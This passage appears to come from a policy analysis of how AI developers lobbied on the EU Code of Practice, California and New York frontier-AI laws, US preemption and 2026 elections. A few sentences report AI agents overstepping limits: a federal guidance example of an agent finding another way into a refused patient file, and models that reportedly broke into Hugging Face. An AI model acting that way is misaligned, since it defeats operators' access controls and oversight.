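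This argument is compatible with the findings on public comments, since one well-known benchmark may be enough to change what officials discuss, even without dozens of citations. But the same behaviour could have an innocent explanation. Regulators need ways to measure safety, developers are often best placed to build them, and a voluntary test can be in use years before a law. A developer's response to a proposal to make its test compulsory and have an outside body check the results would be better evidence of its motives. A company that wanted only to improve safety would have less reason to object than one that hoped to avoid oversight.

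Whether a company has a seat on a committee is therefore weak evidence of how much influence it has. Large technology companies had people on both committees in the dispute over quality management, yet the Commission rejected the standard they wanted. Developers did not need a committee seat for California to turn their voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty, though legislators may have had their own reasons.

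## Changes between drafts of laws and codes

Successive drafts of a rule can give better evidence of companies' influence than committee seats, because they show whether the text moved toward what companies wanted. Researchers can compare what companies requested for a particular provision with the next draft, and check who else requested the same change.

A draft law can move toward what developers asked for without their having caused the change. Suppose the first draft makes developers give hospitals 30 days' notice before they change a model. Developers ask for no notice period, hospitals ask for 60 days, and the next draft sets 10. If the health ministry had also asked for 10 days, because urgent security fixes cannot wait a month, the developers' request may have made no difference. Comparing drafts also misses any rule that companies kept out of the first draft, and it can mislead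 if drafters start with strict wording that they expect to weaken.

### Who drafted the EU Code

*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the Code of Practice fills in for technical standards while other bodies write them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, taking comments from about 1,000 participants. The first three drafts appeared on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text followed on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

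Developers had better access to the drafters than most participants did. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that the expert chairs of the working groups held separate workshops for companies that make general-purpose models. Nearly half of the companies reportedly invited were American. Other participants could not unmute themselves in the meetings. They submitted questions through an online platform and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

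In January 2025, Google made the opposite complaint to the European Commission, that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Both complaints can be accurate, since a small group may be outnumbered in a large meeting and still get more of the drafters' time. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied that anyone had received "structural favouring".

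Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the Commission organise the drafting. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and the research institute CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that two campaign groups planned to complain to the Ombudsman. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. They could have left out inconvenient comments, but the investigation found no example of this.

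Developers' strongest source of influence may have been their freedom not to sign the code. A code that no leading developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission, and one civil society representative thought officials would therefore concede "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) make the same argument in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, and add that the Commission gave a few US companies exclusive access to the latest text near the end of drafting. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission, but the article is an opinion piece and does not identify its sources for the claim about access.

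### The list of risks

The Code's strictest duties concern systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The second draft required developers to assess the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". In confidential papers sent to EU governments, Google and Microsoft asked for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft made that change.

The two companies used identical wording. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that they coordinated their positions, although both might have copied a trade association's text. Either way, the next draft made the specific change they had requested, which is better evidence of influence than a general softening of the text would be.

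But there was also a legal argument for the change. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A small, old program that sorts job applications can also discriminate, so an expert with no interest in helping Google might have doubted that discrimination met the definition. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does not give this reason in its introduction, which says only that the drafters refined the commitments after a thorough review of feedback on the second draft.

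Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, to object to the changes. They said that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Civil society groups made a similar complaint in an open letter.

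The final Code restored part of what had been lost in earlier drafts. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider a longer list of possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic for their own model. A developer must therefore consider discrimination but may conclude that it needs no further assessment.

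A bank that uses a general-purpose model to evaluate loan applications might have learned something useful from a mandatory assessment. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems still cover credit scoring, but they put the main burden on the company that sells the finished system. Civil society groups had objected to this shift of responsibility from the model's developer to the firms that build on it.

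### Outside evaluation

Companies had less success opposing outside evaluation, which could delay a release while they waited for an evaluator. The third draft called for independent experts to evaluate models with systemic risk, according to the trade association techUK (2025). The law firm Slaughter and May reported that other industry bodies called the external assessments "burdensome".

The final Code kept the requirement for outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after searching. The first exception could save a lot of work for a company that releases small updates every few weeks. It also lets the developer make the initial judgement that two models are similar, which OpenAI got wrong with its sycophantic update in 2025.

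Google and Microsoft complained that the Code went beyond the AI Act, which was a reasonable legal objection to this requirement. Article 55 of the Act obliges developers of these models to evaluate them and to conduct adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It does not state that the testers must come from outside the company.

The Commission has since treated outside evaluation as a legal duty. On 29 August 2026, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information under the Act, including questions about independent external evaluations (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In November, Virkkunen told journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The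 Code may therefore affect how officials interpret the law, including for companies that never signed it.

### Transparency, copyright and energy

The first draft already asked developers to document their models' architecture, computing resources, energy consumption and limitations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The third draft put such details into the standard form for regulators and downstream providers. But Hugging Face's response to the third draft, *EU AI Act* (2025), criticised it for reducing transparency overall and warned that this would hurt smaller organisations.

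Hugging Face hosts openly available models, so it would benefit commercially if larger companies disclosed more. Its complaint shows that companies did not all want the same Code. Firms that build on other people's models gain from stronger disclosure rules, which developers with valuable secrets have a commercial reason to oppose.

Copyright caused the fiercest dispute. An early draft would have required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft argued that this would reverse the burden of proof, and the third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Authors' organisations wanted stricter requirements, including a list of every work used in training, but did not get them. A person at a non-profit organisation said that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to"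 its resistance on copyright. The sums at stake may explain that resistance, since a developer could face claims from thousands of rights holders over data it has already used.

The third draft also removed performance indicators and gave developers more freedom to choose how to meet the Code's aims, according to a summary by LexisNexis. This freedom benefits companies, but it can also make a rule last longer, because a fixed test may be useless a year later. The LexisNexis summary describes the change as a move toward results, while the campaigners' report describes it as a retreat from obligations.

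The final Code may also require less than the AI Act does on energy. The Act requires developers to document how much energy a model uses. If they do not know, they can base the figure on the computing resources used, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency*. But the Code lets developers leave out the figure if they lack "critical information" from a computing or hardware supplier, according to the Green Software Foundation. This exemption is most useful to companies that rent their computing power, such as Anthropic. A drafter could have added it simply to avoid demanding figures that some developers do not have, so it does not prove that these companies asked for it.

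Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman in October 2025 that the exemption contradicted the Act. The Commission had told him that it could only accept or reject the Code as a whole. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. She asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual provisions and how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity across the EU.

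The inquiry appears to be over, since Anjinho announced on 8 October 2026 that she had closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy consumption. She also encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026)), but this does not change the Code.

### Who signed, and who else wanted a weaker Code

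OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, avoiding the transparency and copyright commitments. Meta refused to sign. It had announced its refusal in February 2025, months before the final text existed, so its decision cannot have depended on the last round of changes.

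These choices do not fit the simplest growth explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside capital, yet they accepted the whole Code, while Meta, which could pay for compliance from its advertising income, did not. Signing has commercial value because it makes compliance easier to prove, which may matter more to a company that sells mainly to cautious businesses than to Meta.

Governments were also pressing for a weaker Code. The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to it, and Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025. At the same summit, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of making Europe a leading AI continent, and Virkkunen promised to implement the Act in an innovation-friendly way. The third draft appeared a month later. The companies' influence is clearest on discrimination, where they made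 a specific request, but the effect of their lobbying on the general loosening is hard to separate from what officials already wanted.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

California's legislature passed its first bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed a different bill, SB 53, a year later. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, which cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that only the largest training runs pass.

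| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those whose model cost more than $100 million to train | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Developers publish a plan, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Developers publish a plan and follow it |
| Release | Not allowed if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
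| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power for training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on computing power to train a model could have paid a $10 million penalty for a first violation. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes during the third quarter of 2026.

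Anthropic's letters show the clearest link between a company's request and a change in SB 1047. In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a proposed state agency and stopped the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. In August, legislators removed the agency and largely limited penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. They also weakened the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

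Anthropic weakened the bill and then gave it cautious support. If it had only wanted to stop the bill, it could have opposed it throughout, as other developers did. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. Elon Musk backed it, although his company xAI was raising large sums to catch up with its rivals.

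Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model would be used in a risky setting. Taken at face value, his objection implied that the law should cover more models. But SB 53 also concentrates on the largest models, and puts most of its duties on companies with high revenue. Its lighter duties may therefore have mattered more to him than its coverage.

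Expert advice, as well as lobbying, may have shaped SB 53. After the veto, Newsom consulted a group of experts, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents, all of which are in SB 53. The experts also saw value in outside assessment, and an earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement shortly before they passed the bill, a change that moved the text away from the experts' advice and toward what most of the industry wanted.

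Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not formally endorse the bill, but asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had joined the EU Code or a federal testing agreement. The law met part of this request by letting the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports in place of its own. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet had opposed the bill, so a company could appear open to regulation while a group it helped fund argued against the bill.

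### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and they passed the amendments in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
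| Release | Not allowed if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The new threshold could exempt a well-funded newcomer from the act's main duties. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion and spends $1 billion training a frontier model before it has any customers. The original act would have covered it, but the amended act does not impose the main duties until its revenue passes $500 million, even though its first model might be as dangerous as an established developer's. Because this helps newcomers, it counts against the theory that large developers shaped the act as a barrier to entry.

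The penalties fell to a tenth of their original level after developers complained about them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned in June 2025 that the act could bring fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations, which he saw as a risk to smaller companies. The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta and IBM, called the bill unworkable. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the version that Hochul signed and continued to ask for a federal law.

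Hochul had her own reason to bring the act closer to SB 53, since two large states with similar rules could set a common standard. Most of the changes moved New York toward California's text, including the removal of the ban on unsafe releases. Both a developer that wanted one set of rules and a governor who wanted a shared standard would have supported them. Federal officials were also threatening to override state AI laws. The timing cannot show how much the companies added to these pressures, although they clearly preferred the result. The campaign against Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the state assembly, was in addition to this ordinary lobbying.

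The deadline for reporting incidents is an exception, because New York kept its limit of 72 hours. If Hochul had copied California's SB 53, which allows 15 days in most cases, developers would have had 12 more days to report. The shorter deadline affects hospitals only indirectly, because developers report to the state and not to their customers, but a regulator that learns of a fault within three days can warn people sooner.

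### Audits, liability and limits on release

Across these laws, developers have supported transparency more readily than limits on release. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 with more confidence than it had shown for SB 1047, and OpenAI moved from opposing SB 1047 to welcoming the amended RAISE Act. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act banned the release of unsafe models. Growth incentives predict this pattern, because publishing a plan rarely delays a product, while a ban on release could cost a developer months of sales.

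Sincere doubts about the rules could produce the same pattern. An "unreasonable risk" is hard to define for a technology that nobody can test reliably, and a developer might fear that a court would judge its decision in hindsight. Legislators also find transparency easier to write into law and defend in public.

Several cases do not fit the pattern. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support even though the amended bill still contained annual audits, a shutdown requirement and a ban on unsafe releases. Musk also supported it. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a Code that includes outside evaluation, while Meta rejected it. xAI accepted the safety chapter and refused the transparency one, the reverse of what the pattern predicts, although that chapter would have exposed it to few immediate penalties.

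Illinois' SB 315 goes further than SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act by requiring outside audits. A growing company can accept an audit more easily than a ban on release, because the auditor can criticise a model without stopping its sale. If a bad audit triggered a delay, the audit requirement would have much the same effect as a ban, and a developer's position on such a requirement would be better evidence of its priorities.

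California's AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors rather than developers. The bill would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. Honest auditors would gain from having fewer careless competitors. The bill would not by itself require any developer to hire an auditor, so developers have little to lose from it. A developer's support for it would therefore be weak evidence that the developer wanted closer scrutiny.

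As introduced in 2025, SB 813, another California bill, would let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models as safe. Developers of certified models would gain a legal defence if someone sued them for injury or property damage. Ball proposed a similar exchange in his framework for private governance. Developers might welcome the scrutiny because they are sure of their models, or accept it simply because they want protection from lawsuits.

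The effect on deployers depends on how strict certification is. If the records firm's supplier was certified and its model omitted an allergy, the patient might find it harder to win damages from the developer and sue the records firm or the hospital instead. Strict certification might prevent enough errors to make up for this, but lenient certification would leave the errors in place and shift more of their cost to deployers. Developers would choose among competing certifiers, so unless the state checked the certifiers' work, they would be tempted to be lenient, as auditors paid by developers are.

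## Election money and changes in government policy

A new administration can change far more at once than developers can by bargaining over the wording of a state bill. It can rewrite the mandate of the agency that sets standards or try to cancel state laws. Technology companies lobbied for some of the policy changes of 2025 and 2026, though elected officials also had their own aims. The companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections.

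### A new mandate for the US safety institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) says the institute focused on defining the risks of AI and advising on how to reduce them. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

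The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* makes the centre the industry's main government contact for testing and research. The centre arranges voluntary tests with developers, helps companies write voluntary standards and checks foreign AI systems for back doors. Its evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Abroad, it must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

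Testing for the worst dangers therefore continued. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. But an agency that has to oppose foreign regulation and promote American products is less free to criticise those products. The focus on national security also leaves out the hospital's main worry, a model that omits allergies from discharge summaries, because that error threatens patients rather than the state.

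The new mandate suits developers, but Lutnick gave a political reason for it, saying officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. OpenAI later asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so it probably did not simply want a weak examiner. It may still have had a commercial reason, because it had already asked California to accept a federal testing agreement in place of state requirements, and that argument is stronger if the federal tester is credible.

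The White House also ordered changes to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. One likely target is a section on prioritising "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" in risk management. A year later NIST was still working on the revision.

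Developers gain little from most of these deletions because the framework was voluntary. The deletions fit the administration's wider political aims much better than any developer's interest in cutting costs. Misinformation is a partial exception, because chatbots can produce it and companies may feel less pressure to measure it once the framework no longer mentions it.

### What the centre has produced

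The centre has struggled to do even its narrower job. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press story in La Nación. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

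The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The Associated Press gave no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect one while the reports stay unpublished.

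Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises them).

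These practices are fairly demanding. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that developers should use independent outside auditors, assess the risks before each training run, and expect agents to find weaknesses in their restrictions. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and breaks its operator's limits. If a hospital's agent were refused access to a patient's file and found another way in on its own, that could be a control incident. If a malicious email had tricked the agent into doing so, the document would count the action as instructed, and the hospital would have an ordinary cybersecurity problem.

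The guidance appeared three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so new evidence probably influenced it more than lobbying did. But developers can ignore the guidance without penalty, and they can do the same with the centre's next project, a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, which it opened for comment in November (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

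### Attempts to override state laws

With so little binding federal regulation, the strictest American rules for developers come from the states. Industry groups and the Trump administration have sought preemption, which would let federal law override those state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and a companion article, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), describe most of the steps in the table.

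| Date | Attempt | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A budget bill contains a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate removes it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republican lawmakers try to revive preemption | Congress passes no law |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 creates a task force to sue states and denies some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws | The Justice Department goes to court over Colorado's law |
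| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress passes no law |
| June 2026 | A bipartisan House draft proposes a three-year freeze | State lawmakers from both parties object |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comments on a claim that federal rules already displace conflicting state AI laws | The statement is still a proposal in late November |
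| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding certain duties for developers | One of its two sponsors starts rewriting it |

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) covered the second attempt at preemption, and *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covered the June 2026 draft. By the start of December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrode state AI laws.

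The administration has nevertheless influenced state laws without one. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a transparency bill for frontier developers and considered it "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work for Google, later defeated a sitting senator in his party's primary with 69.5% of the vote, so his support for regulation evidently did not turn most Republican voters against him.

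Elon Musk's xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act in court, as did the Justice Department. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have encouraged the change, but legislators may also have had their own doubts about the original act.

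The industry's main argument is that complying with different state laws is costly. A company that sells in all 50 states may have to meet 50 definitions of the same product, which would be hardest for small firms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 131 state AI bills that became law in 2025. It estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises output.

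Opponents of preemption object less to a national standard than to a freeze without adequate federal rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes Fiefia's complaint that "three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers of CCIA replied that preemption was not an end in itself and that companies wanted consistent rules.

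As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still regulate deployers. In Laufer and colleagues' game-theoretic model, the creator profits most when strict rules apply only to the specialist, and the bill would limit states to roughly that arrangement. But the act would also impose federal duties on developers, so their total burden would depend on how strict those duties were.

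Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, proposed in November to turn its ceiling into a floor, which would displace only weaker state laws. If the federal act gave developers 15 days to report an incident and a state required reports within 72 hours, a ceiling would block the state's deadline, while a floor would allow it. Courts might find it harder to decide whether a state law is weaker if it requires an outside audit but allows more time for reports.

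Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and may add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. The industry had the president's support and a Republican Congress for almost two years but did not get the national standard it wanted.

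### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for the companies to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026).

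The accord is much weaker in substance than California's SB 53, although it includes a request for an auditor and SB 53 requires no outside audit. A developer that hired a lenient auditor, or none, would face no penalty. Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing", and La Nación noted in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The accord could gain some force indirectly if a company copied the accord's promises into the safety framework that California law obliges it to follow.

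Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and xAI had accepted only one chapter of it, yet both signed the accord. They may have been more willing to sign because the accord has no enforcement and so would do little to restrict a growing company. Refusing a president who can award contracts and start investigations would also have been awkward. The federal government was already considering new controls after the summer's attacks, so the companies had reason to show that they could regulate themselves.

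### American pressure and European delay

The US government also pushed for weaker rules in Europe with its letter against the Code of Practice. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving it in spring 2025, according to Kroet. A few weeks later, Lutnick made resisting foreign regulation part of CAISI's mandate.

Some campaigners think the companies were behind this pressure. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates corporate power, argues that large technology companies used the Trump administration when their own lobbying fell short. It reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. That sum covers all digital rules and doesn't show who asked for the letter. An administration that wants American dominance in AI would probably have objected to the Code anyway.

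SOMO also traces the industry's influence to the beginning of the AI Act. In 2018 the Commission appointed an expert group on AI ethics, and SOMO counts 37 of its 56 members as representatives of the technology industry. The Commission later built the act on product safety law, which leaves much of the detail to standards committees with many industry members. SOMO attributes this choice to the expert group, but officials may simply have used a familiar method, since the EU had regulated products from toys to lifts this way for decades.

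The largest change to the act itself was the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A bank that buys a loan-scoring system therefore has to wait 16 months longer for the legal protections.

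Industry groups had long warned that the act would harm Europe's competitiveness. SOMO cites one think tank's claim that it would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. But the harmonised standards were also late. Without them, the records firm would have had to work out for itself how to prove that its software was accurate enough, so officials would have had good reason to postpone the duties even without lobbying.

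Late standards explain why the EU chose a delay, but not why it chose one of this length. Lobbying may have influenced the length, and some participants suspected large companies of having slowed the standards. But other parts of the Omnibus suggest that deregulation was not the whole explanation. It added bans on AI systems that generate intimate imagery of people or child sexual abuse material, and it left the main duties of general-purpose model providers in force. If frontier developers had controlled the process, they would presumably have postponed their own duties before those of firms that sell hiring software.

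They still gain something from the delay, because the records firm has less reason to demand detailed test results from its supplier until it has to satisfy a regulator itself.

### Two campaign networks

In the United States, the industry also tried to influence who would write the rules. Two networks of super PACs dominated the contest over AI in 2026. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates directly. The table combines fundraising totals that Scripps News published before the election with spending and results from a Bloomberg story written soon after the election and carried by NDTV Profit.

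| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave about half the money |
| Aim | A single national set of light rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Money spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

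Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and many smaller AI companies. Brockman is OpenAI's president. Leading the Future argues that differing state laws would crush innovation and help China overtake the United States. It copied a method cryptocurrency investors used in 2024, when their super PAC, Fairshake, backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found that the two networks also shared staff, including the strategist Josh Vlasto.

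Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First. Carson told the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* that the attempt to repeat the crypto campaign had forced his side to respond. He cited polls in which more than 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit in February 2026, and its donations later totaled about $40 million, roughly what it earned every five hours in the third quarter. According to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily.

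Outside these networks, Meta planned to put $65 million into super PACs for state elections. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, while OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $1.02 million.

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who had entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in October 2025. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June 2026 and blamed AI "oligarchs".

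The result is weak evidence of how voters saw AI regulation, because much of the advertising avoided the subject. Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts for immigration enforcement. Bores called the claims false and said he had left over that work. Bores's side spent nearly twice as much on the race as Leading the Future did, so money alone cannot explain his defeat.

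Soon after the first advertisements ran, Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering a weaker version of the RAISE Act. The campaign may have added to the pressure on her, but the network had spent only about $118,000 against Bores in the week before, and she had her own reasons to bring the act closer to California's law.

The victory also cost Leading the Future further donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, who had already given $25 million, backed out of giving another $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. A developer that competes for scarce researchers cannot easily ignore what they think of its politics, so in this case the need to grow may have restrained spending against regulation.

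### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but these figures do not show which network changed more results. For example, a group that backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95% chance of winning, and 8 in even contests can expect 42 wins out of 48 even if its money has no effect. If another group backs 17 candidates who each have a 40% chance and 10 of them win, its success rate is far lower, but it has about three more winners than expected.

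This seems close to what happened. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future supported plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. It lost at least one riskier race, in South Carolina, where it spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate. Public First helped elect the architects of two state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. But Democrats did very well that year, and some of Public First's candidates would have won without its help.

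Winning candidates may also disappoint their donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another major beneficiary, wants "federal guardrails". Donating to candidates in safe seats may still be worthwhile, because it can get donors a hearing when Congress drafts a law.

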